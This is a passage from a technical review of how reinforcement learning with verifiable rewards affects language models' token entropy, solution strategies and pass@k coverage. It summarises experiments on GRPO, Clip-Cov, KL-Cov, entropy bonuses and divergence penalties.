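Under the simplest algorithm, training favors the more common of two correct methods. Suppose a model adds the primes in order 60% of the time, pairs them off 30% of the time and is wrong 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so each correct method has an advantage of +0.1. Each method's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for adding in order and 0.03 for pairing. Adding in order therefore becomes more likely relative to pairing, even though both methods earn the same reward. This continues until the model stops making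 mistakes, when every advantage is zero.

The natural policy gradient, another algorithm, changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone, so the two methods would keep their ratio of two to one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for idealised training, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards do not change the ratio, but any lasting difference gradually eliminates the outcome with the lower reward. The paper concludes that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

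Chance matters as well, because in practice training samples only a few outputs per prompt. A correct method that a model uses 2% of the time will be missing from about 85% of groups of eight. In those groups, training may reinforce other correct methods and make the rare one less likely. The rare method is strongly reinforced when it does appear, so the effects may balance on average. But if it is missing from many groups in a row, it can become so rare that training almost never samples it again.

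### Removed errors and lost strategies

A fall in entropy may mean that a model makes fewer kinds of mistake, or that it has lost good alternatives. Yu and colleagues separate these possibilities by splitting the entropy of whole outputs into parts. Let p be the chance of a correct answer, and let Z be the strategy that a correct output uses. If every correct output also reasons validly,

$$H(Y) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong}) + p\,\big[H(Z \mid \text{correct}) + H(Y \mid Z, \text{correct})\big]$$

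The first term, $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The other terms measure variety among wrong outputs, in strategy among correct outputs, and in wording within each strategy. The full version adds terms for outputs that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The split is exact because each output is either right or wrong and, if right, belongs to one strategy.

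For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are wrong and spread evenly over eight texts. The other half are correct and spread evenly over two strategies, each with two wordings. Training then removes every error, and the model either keeps both strategies and their wordings or keeps only one strategy, expressed in four equally likely wordings.

| Part of the entropy, nats | Before training | Both strategies kept | One strategy lost |
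|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety among wrong outputs | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of strategy | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wording within a strategy | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Total | 2.43 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The two trained models have the same accuracy and total entropy, but only one can still solve the problem in two ways.

Average token entropy is a weighted average of the entropy of correct and wrong outputs. Yu and colleagues found that wrong outputs had higher token entropy than correct ones on the same questions in all 12 of their comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. Entropy should therefore fall somewhat just because a model becomes more accurate. If correct outputs average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.32 to 0.24, even if the average within each group stays the same. Higher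 accuracy alone can't explain a fall to nearly zero, because even perfect accuracy would leave the average at 0.2 nats.

The 12 comparisons come from Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on six objectives, GRPO and five variants that treat entropy differently. The share of strategies kept is the effective number of strategies after training, $e^{H(Z \mid \text{correct})}$, divided by its value before training. A language model sorted the solutions by strategy, and people checked a sample of its work.

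| Objective | 3B: average accuracy, % | 3B: strategies kept, % | 7B: average accuracy, % | 7B: strategies kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 91.1 | 33.4 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 96.0 | 28.6 | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 94.8 | 35.7 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 99.9 | 31.0 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 83.7 | 31.4 | 85.9 |

Entropy did not rank the six objectives by accuracy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower than GRPO. On the larger model, KL-Cov scored highest and Clip-Cov lowest. (The larger Clip-Cov run later failed completely, with outputs that ran to the token limit, so its figures come from a version saved before that.)

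Some of this disorder may be noise. The study trained each model once per objective, with a single random seed, and two of its five tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A real relationship between entropy and accuracy could be hard to detect this way, and larger models might behave differently.

GTPO's result is harder to attribute to noise. It drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its accuracy on MATH500 was within three points of GRPO's at both model sizes. It also lost more strategies than any other objective, but still kept about 84% on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one.

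## Does lower entropy mean fewer ways of solving a problem?

The second premise of the case against RLVR is that lower token entropy makes a model's outputs to the same prompt more alike. Measuring token entropy alone isn't enough to test this, but researchers can test it directly on tasks where a program checks the answers. They can count how many problems a model solves at least once, how many different answers it gives and, for some puzzles, how many of the possible solutions it finds.

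### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

Average accuracy barely reflects rare successes. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, but average accuracy (pass@1) on the problem drops by less than one percentage point. Researchers therefore use pass@k with k in the hundreds or thousands to measure coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

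Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute over coverage with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, code and questions about images.

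In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt, % | Solved within 256 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by three points and lowered coverage by more than four.

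A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A publicly released RLVR version of it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's outputs on the only two problems they checked.

### Guesses, cut-off traces and chance

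In mathematics, an output counts as correct under pass@k if its final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. This flaw could favour the base model, because its wrong answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses evidently don't explain most of the base model's successes, although the AIME samples are tiny. Luck is also unlikely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues have proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires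 correct reasoning, and RLVR looks better on it.

Limits on output length can also distort the comparison, because an output that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR, an RLVR model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its starting model on 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model reached the limit on 30.6% of outputs and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, and the starting model never overtook DeepScaleR. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few outputs reached the limit, and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR.

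Yang also tested whether such crossovers could be due to chance. To pass the test, an RLVR model had to lead clearly at some small k and trail clearly at some larger k. Of nine public RLVR models tested at their usual token limits, including four from the study by Yue and colleagues, only one passed. It no longer passed after a correction for testing several models.

A cleaner comparison used 1,060 new competition problems, 128 attempts at each and a limit of 32,000 tokens:

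| RLVR model | Change in pass@1, points | Change in pass@128, points | Clear crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Some RLVR models lose coverage, but the loss here was only about two points, and the two larger models had no detectable loss.

### More uncertain tokens, fewer answers

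Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the loss by raising the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The RLVR model's coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Lower entropy was therefore at most part of the cause, although a higher temperature adds randomness at every token and may not bring back a particular lost method.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared token entropy with answer entropy. To calculate answer entropy, they sampled 32 outputs per problem and applied the entropy formula to the share of outputs that ended in each answer. The figures below are averages over five mathematics tests, before and after RLVR.

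| RLVR model | Accuracy, % | Token entropy, nats | Answer entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO, 32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason, 7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

Token entropy does not reliably indicate how varied a model's answers are. In two models, token entropy rose while the answers became more alike. The models in the last two rows were trained from the same starting model, and the one that finished with lower token entropy had slightly higher answer entropy.

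Answer entropy measures how much a model's final answers vary, not how many methods it uses. These problems usually have one correct answer, so greater accuracy would also lower answer entropy, though Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as a collapse onto fewer solutions.

Their counts of solved problems are more informative. They drew at least a thousand outputs per problem from ProRL and its starting model, on 3,404 problems in mathematics, science, logic, code and factual knowledge. Both models solved 2,400 of the problems. ProRL solved 36 that its starting model did not, and failed on 163 that its starting model solved. So a model can lose coverage even when its token entropy rises.

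### Every solution to a number puzzle

A model that has lost all but one of its methods for solving a problem is still counted as solving it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) detects such losses using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every valid solution, so coverage can be measured here as the share of them that a model finds.

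They followed two training runs on versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, sampling 320 outputs per puzzle:

| Run and step | pass@1, % | pass@256, % | Share of solutions found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

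Zhou and Li report that coverage fell 67% under PPO, measured from step 50. They started from that step because fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs were in a valid format. The final model found slightly more solutions than the untrained model and solved many more puzzles. RLVR first made solutions accessible, partly by teaching the format, and then narrowed the range of solutions the model found.

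The narrowing also affected puzzles the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

To locate the loss, the researchers grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. Both solutions above share the entrance "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through entrance b is then a product:

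$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{choose } b) \times P(\text{finish} \mid b)$$

They took valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability the model assigned to each token early and late in training. Under PPO, tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less probable on average (4.50 nats), while later tokens became about 1.3 times less probable (0.28 nats). GRPO showed the same imbalance.

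In a second experiment, the researchers chose the opening of the solution by starting the model's output with a few words, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and then let it continue. At step 275, the PPO model completed a solution with the chosen opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. Picking among the possible continuations at random would have succeeded about 7% of the time. With the same kind of hint, the step-50 model succeeded only 11.3% of the time, so training had made the model better at finishing routes that it was choosing less often.

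The model could still finish even the routes it had stopped starting on its own. It had used 28 entrances at step 50 that it never used in 320 free attempts at step 275. When given these entrances, it finished 52.9% of attempts, about the same as before (47.5%).

Asking the final model for a different method barely helped, and raising the temperature helped slightly but lowered accuracy. Blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50 worked better, though the recovery was only partial. On 100 puzzles with 64 attempts each, blending raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. Splitting the attempts between the final model and the step-50 model raised the share to 21.1% but lowered average accuracy from 27.8% to 16.1%.

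Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, but individual cases show a similar loss. In one GSM8K problem, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and has 110 left. In 10 of its 59 correct outputs, a Qwen base model worked backwards to last year's total (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50). After RLVR, none of 64 outputs did so, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. Pass@64 was perfect for both models, so that metric could not detect the loss of this method.

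### When the right start does not help

Some lost problems stay unsolved even with a hint. Yang studied "locked" problems, which a starting model solved at least once but its RLVR version never solved. ProRL had 33 of these among the 1,060 competition problems. It usually finished its outputs on them properly, but more than half of the outputs gave the problem's most common wrong answer.

Difficulty alone did not determine which problems became locked. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

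Chance accounts for some of the locked problems. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 128 and training leaves it unchanged, the model will fail all 128 attempts about 37% of the time. ProRL failed to solve 44% of the problems that the starting model had solved exactly once. But in an earlier evaluation, 13 of 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct trace on nine locked problems. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. It did so in only 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. On another locked problem, one trace contained the step needed for the right answer, 179/250, followed by doubt and a return to the usual wrong answer, 89/125.

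The two hint experiments tested different things. A Countdown solution needs only 6 to 10 more tokens after the opening, while a long competition solution gives the model many chances to return to a wrong answer. Yang also selected problems that had remained unsolved after thousands of attempts. Zhou and Li used ordinary mathematics problems and gave RLVR models opening calculations that the models no longer used. The models then reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. Models seem able to complete most of the solutions they no longer start on such problems, but a few hard problems may need more than a new opening.

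### Training that keeps or extends coverage

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It describes reinforcement learning run for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and other measures to keep entropy from collapsing. It argues that base models outperform RLVR-trained models at large k mainly in subjects the base models have already learned well, and that RLVR can extend what a model can do in other subjects.

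The counts by Wu and colleagues partly support this. Of the 36 problems that only the ProRL model solved, 31 were outside mathematics, and its gains included puzzles such as colouring a graph. But it could no longer solve 107 other problems outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to better formatting and to combining steps that the starting model could already do separately. Whether combining steps in this way counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since most human solutions also combine familiar steps.

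Training a model to imitate solutions gives it information that a right-or-wrong reward does not, and seems to widen coverage more reliably than RLVR. The same study trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, one by imitation and one with RLVR. Across six tests with 256 attempts per problem, the imitation copy solved 101 problems that the original model had not, and failed 50 that the original had solved. The RLVR copy gained 48 and lost 112. Yang found a smaller difference in the same direction on 3,000 new problems. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, four small GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than their base model, while one trained by imitation solved 24 more.

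This information matters most on problems that a model always fails, where every GRPO advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find those at or just beyond a model's reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. A training method that includes RLVR can therefore extend coverage, although the teacher contributed part of the gain here.

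Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, kept the right-or-wrong reward and changed the way the model learns from it. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add random noise to each copy's weights and score the copies on the training problems. The model then moves towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

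Here θ stands for the model's weights, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy i, $z_i$ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the step size.

Evolution strategies, using 32 noisy copies of the model and about the same total computation as GRPO, raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting models' scores. GRPO raised pass@1 more, but after training on GSM8K, its pass@16 and pass@32 were both below the starting model's in 15 of 18 comparisons. In one model the researchers tracked closely, token entropy fell substantially under GRPO and stayed largely stable under evolution strategies.

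These results suggest that the loss comes from how GRPO uses verifiable rewards, not from the rewards alone. The evidence is limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters and to 32 attempts. One of the main examples is GPQA, whose questions have four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 there may reflect varied guesses. The same pattern on MATH500 is more convincing because its questions are not multiple-choice.

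The effect of RLVR also depends on the model's earlier training. Zhou and Li examined Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that went through fine-tuning and preference training before RLVR. RLVR raised its average pass@64 on six mathematics tests from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats. In a Qwen model of the same size that went straight from base model to RLVR, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% and pass@64 barely rose.

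### How far the 2025 claim reaches

The claim that RLVR cannot extend a model's abilities dates from 2025 and is based on open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

Since then, AI systems have produced mathematics far beyond those tests. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, and outsiders can't give its base model thousands of attempts at the same problems, so the results don't establish that RLVR supplied the new ability. But they make it unsafe to treat the coverage of small models from 2025 as a limit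 on current ones.

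## Entropy regularisation and related fixes

Many researchers have tried to keep a model's token entropy from falling so that RLVR doesn't narrow the range of its outputs. Some add a reward for uncertainty. Others loosen a clipping limit, limit updates from the tokens that lower entropy most, or change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Token entropy is a poor guide to coverage, so higher entropy alone doesn't show that a method works, and accuracy and pass@k are better tests.

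### A bonus for uncertainty

The oldest method adds the average token entropy H to the training objective, with a weight α:

$$J = \text{average reward} + \alpha H$$

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive how entropy responds to each token's logit, z(v):

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z(v)} = p(v)\,\big(-\log p(v) - H\big)$$

The bonus therefore raises tokens whose probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. This formula doesn't include the reward, so the bonus raises a rare wrong token as much as an equally rare correct one.

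An entropy bonus can reward noise. Suppose a question needs a one-token answer, and two of the 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary are correct. The policy that maximises reward plus the bonus gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where R is 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight of the bonus. If α is 0.05, the wrong tokens together get under 0.02% of the probability. If α is 0.1, they get 77%, because there are so many of them. Weights in real runs are usually much smaller, but one odd word in a long output rarely changes the final answer, so the reward also discourages it less.

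Cui and colleagues found that simple entropy regularisation did not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and outputs suddenly became longer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "entropy explosion".

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that the right weight was hard to choose in advance because it depended on the training data. They let it adapt to a target entropy, δ. At training step k, with entropy $H_k$, the rule is

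$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If β is 0.001, ten steps with entropy below the target raise the weight c by 0.01. The bonus switches off as soon as entropy reaches the target, but c falls by only 0.001 per step, so the bonus returns at almost full strength if entropy soon dips below the target again.

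After training models on mathematics and code with this rule, He and colleagues reported that accuracy kept improving while entropy stayed above the target. However, the target can be well below the starting entropy, as it was for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model that Wu and colleagues tested.

### More room for rare tokens

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. For a token with advantage A, the objective becomes

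$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-0.2,\ 1+0.28)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If a correct token starts at 1% and rises by the full limit with every batch, it takes about 22 batches to reach 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Changing the limit affects entropy but does not set a target for it. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy rose above its starting value, and rose faster when they updated the model more often per batch. Xu and colleagues saw entropy oscillate. Changing the limit has no effect when the model is updated only once per batch, because ρ is then always 1. Park and colleagues adjusted both limits while training a small Qwen model with real rewards, and entropy moved as their theory predicted.

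### One prompt under a bonus and under Clip-Cov

Cui and colleagues target the small number of tokens that do most to lower entropy. They score each sampled token i by its contribution to the covariance between likelihood and advantage:

$$c_i = \big(\log p_i - \overline{\log p}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

The bars are averages over the batch. The score is high for likely tokens with a high advantage and for unlikely tokens with a low advantage. Clip-Cov leaves a small, random share of the high-scoring tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty that discourages large changes to their probabilities.

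The earlier example shows how this differs from a bonus. The model adds the primes in order 60% of the time, pairs them off 30% of the time and is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose ten outputs match these shares, the wrong one is a guess, and each output's first word reveals its method. GRPO gives each correct output an advantage of +0.33 and the wrong one −3. The first word's covariance score is then 0.13 for adding in order, −0.10 for pairing and 4.21 for guessing.

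The table gives the resulting changes in logits, up to a common step size. The bonus has a weight of 0.5, far above normal, to make its effect visible. Clip-Cov leaves out the guess, which has by far the highest score.

| First word leads to | Reward only | Reward and plain bonus | Clip-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in order, correct | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Pairing off, correct | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
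| Guessing, wrong | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

With the reward alone, adding in order again becomes more likely relative to pairing off. The entropy bonus reverses this but cancels almost a quarter of the push against guessing. Clip-Cov only shrinks the whole update at this word to a tenth of its size, which slows the loss of pairing off but also the removal of the error.

Real training may often resemble this example. Yu and colleagues found that roughly the top 1% of tokens accounted for more than 70% of the positive covariance in wrong outputs, but under 19% in correct ones. The extreme tokens these methods target may therefore often come from wrong outputs.

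Cao and colleagues combine this idea with a KL penalty on all low-entropy tokens, which is stronger for tokens with high covariance. They also start training on problems where the initial model's answers mostly agree. They test the combination on six reasoning benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

### Reweighting the update

Several newer methods keep every token in the update but change how much each one counts. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss of every positive-advantage token by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below a target and rises by 0.05 otherwise.

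Xu and colleagues instead estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. Let U be the total estimated increase in a batch and D the total decrease. They multiply the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ, where

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If D is 0.3 and U is 0.1, λ is 0.5. The increases grow to 0.15 and the decreases shrink to 0.15, so by this estimate the batch leaves entropy unchanged.

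Luo and colleagues give extra weight to the least likely tokens in correct outputs, but only while entropy is below a target. A second version also gives less weight to the least likely tokens in wrong outputs. They prove that, under some assumptions, a small change in weight is enough to make entropy rise instead of fall when outputs are long. A small change is enough because the effects on entropy would average out to zero if advantages were unrelated to token probability, so reweighting only has to overcome the small remaining imbalance.

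In the experiments, training remained stable for more than 5,000 steps on 7-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on two years of AIME problems was 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods.

### A different divergence

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the outputs of the model in training. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

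Suppose the reference model splits its outputs evenly between two correct methods, and training makes the second one rare. The third column of the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the reference model and the trained model with their average.

| Share of the second method | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
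| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.22 |

Reverse KL levels off at 0.69, so the penalty is nearly the same whether the second method is rare or gone. Forward KL keeps growing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that both forward KL and Jensen–Shannon preserve variety, although Jensen–Shannon also levels off in this example.

Before training, Li and colleagues sample eight outputs per problem from the original model. They set aside the problems it solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) and save correct solutions to them. The model then trains on the other problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. On the problems set aside, it receives no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the saved solutions. With forward KL, this amounts to training the model to imitate those solutions.

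They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries in SQL, then tested it on the same kind of query, on a second SQL benchmark and on mathematics:

| Method | SQL, one attempt, % | SQL, pass@16, % | Second SQL test, pass@16, % | Mathematics, average pass@k, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
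| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The clearest benefit was in mathematics, which was not part of the training. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties preserved the model's coverage there, while reverse KL did worse than no penalty. On SQL, every method still had a lower pass@16 than the original model.

Setting problems aside may explain part of the gain, but the choice of divergence also seems to matter. When the researchers tried a family of divergences between the two forms of KL, pass@16 on the second SQL test rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as they moved closer to forward KL. Applying the penalty to all the problems raised it further, to 90.3%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy on the first test to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

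When they trained on mathematics instead, a Qwen model's average pass@k was 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 67.7% under GRPO. Llama's was 54.2%, compared with 51.8% under GRPO, but still slightly below the 55.1% it scored before training. DAPO's upper clipping limit made the Llama training crash, so they set the limit back to 20% for all Llama runs on mathematics.

### Similar accuracy, somewhat better coverage

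Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. They updated the model four times per batch in every row except the last. Mathematics scores are averages over five tests.

| Method | Entropy, nats | Mathematics accuracy, % | Mathematics pass@64, % | Code accuracy, % | IFEval pass@64, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 | 80.5 |
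| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 | 70.4 |
| Higher upper limit | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 | 69.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 | 72.9 |

Preserving entropy hardly changed accuracy in mathematics but improved coverage by two to five points. On MATH500, pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8% under GRPO but was 95.8% with Clip-Cov. The differences between the fixes are less certain, since one more solved AIME problem adds 0.7 points to the average pass@64. Updating only once per batch worked about as well as most of the fixes.

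On the coding test, ordinary GRPO had the highest accuracy in the table despite its very low entropy. Pass@64 on code ranged only from 32% to 35% among the trained models.

Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model overconfident. It raised the probability of correct and wrong outputs alike and narrowed the gap between them. A small entropy bonus reduced both effects, which could be useful even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

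Cui and colleagues' own results are more favourable to their methods. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of a training library's documentation, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. At 32 billion parameters, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The methods may help more in larger models, and Jin and colleagues did not test one that large.

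The 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Jin and colleagues, with six mathematics tests:

| Method | Average accuracy, % | AIME 2024 pass@32, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| Plain bonus | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Higher upper limit | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 |
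| Balanced entropy flow, one update per batch | 52.4 | 62.4 |

The plain bonus produced the runaway entropy described above but lowered AIME coverage by almost ten points. GRPO with one update per batch had the second-highest coverage even though its entropy collapsed. Entropy was therefore a poor predictor of coverage in this experiment.

The change to one update per batch, along with a higher learning rate, also accounts for 4.6 of the 6.9 points that separate balanced entropy flow from ordinary GRPO. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test problems, so all the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. On a smaller Qwen3 model, balancing the entropy flow added 1.8 points to GRPO with one update per batch.

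### A Clip-Cov run that stopped working

In Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The size of the fall is uncertain because their results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600. Outputs ran to the token limit, and the share containing a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

Once nearly every output is wrong, GRPO provides almost no training signal, and Clip-Cov cannot help because it only removes updates. This was a single run, and the smaller Clip-Cov model trained without such a failure. The result shows that Clip-Cov does not guarantee stable training, but it isn't evidence that it usually fails.

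The same experiments suggest that a loss of solution strategies is a better warning sign than entropy. Models that kept more of their strategies tended to have a higher pass@64 on MATH500. On the smaller model, GTPO kept the fewest strategies and scored 85.6%, while the other methods scored between 91.2% and 93.6%. The pattern is tentative because there were only five or six trained models at each size.

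### Tests beyond mathematics and code

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, trained models on medicine, physics and code, using only 32 examples from each subject. They mixed in 384 everyday-knowledge questions. They also added one point to an output's reward if its token entropy rose and fell more like that of an output to an everyday question than like that of any other output in its own subject.

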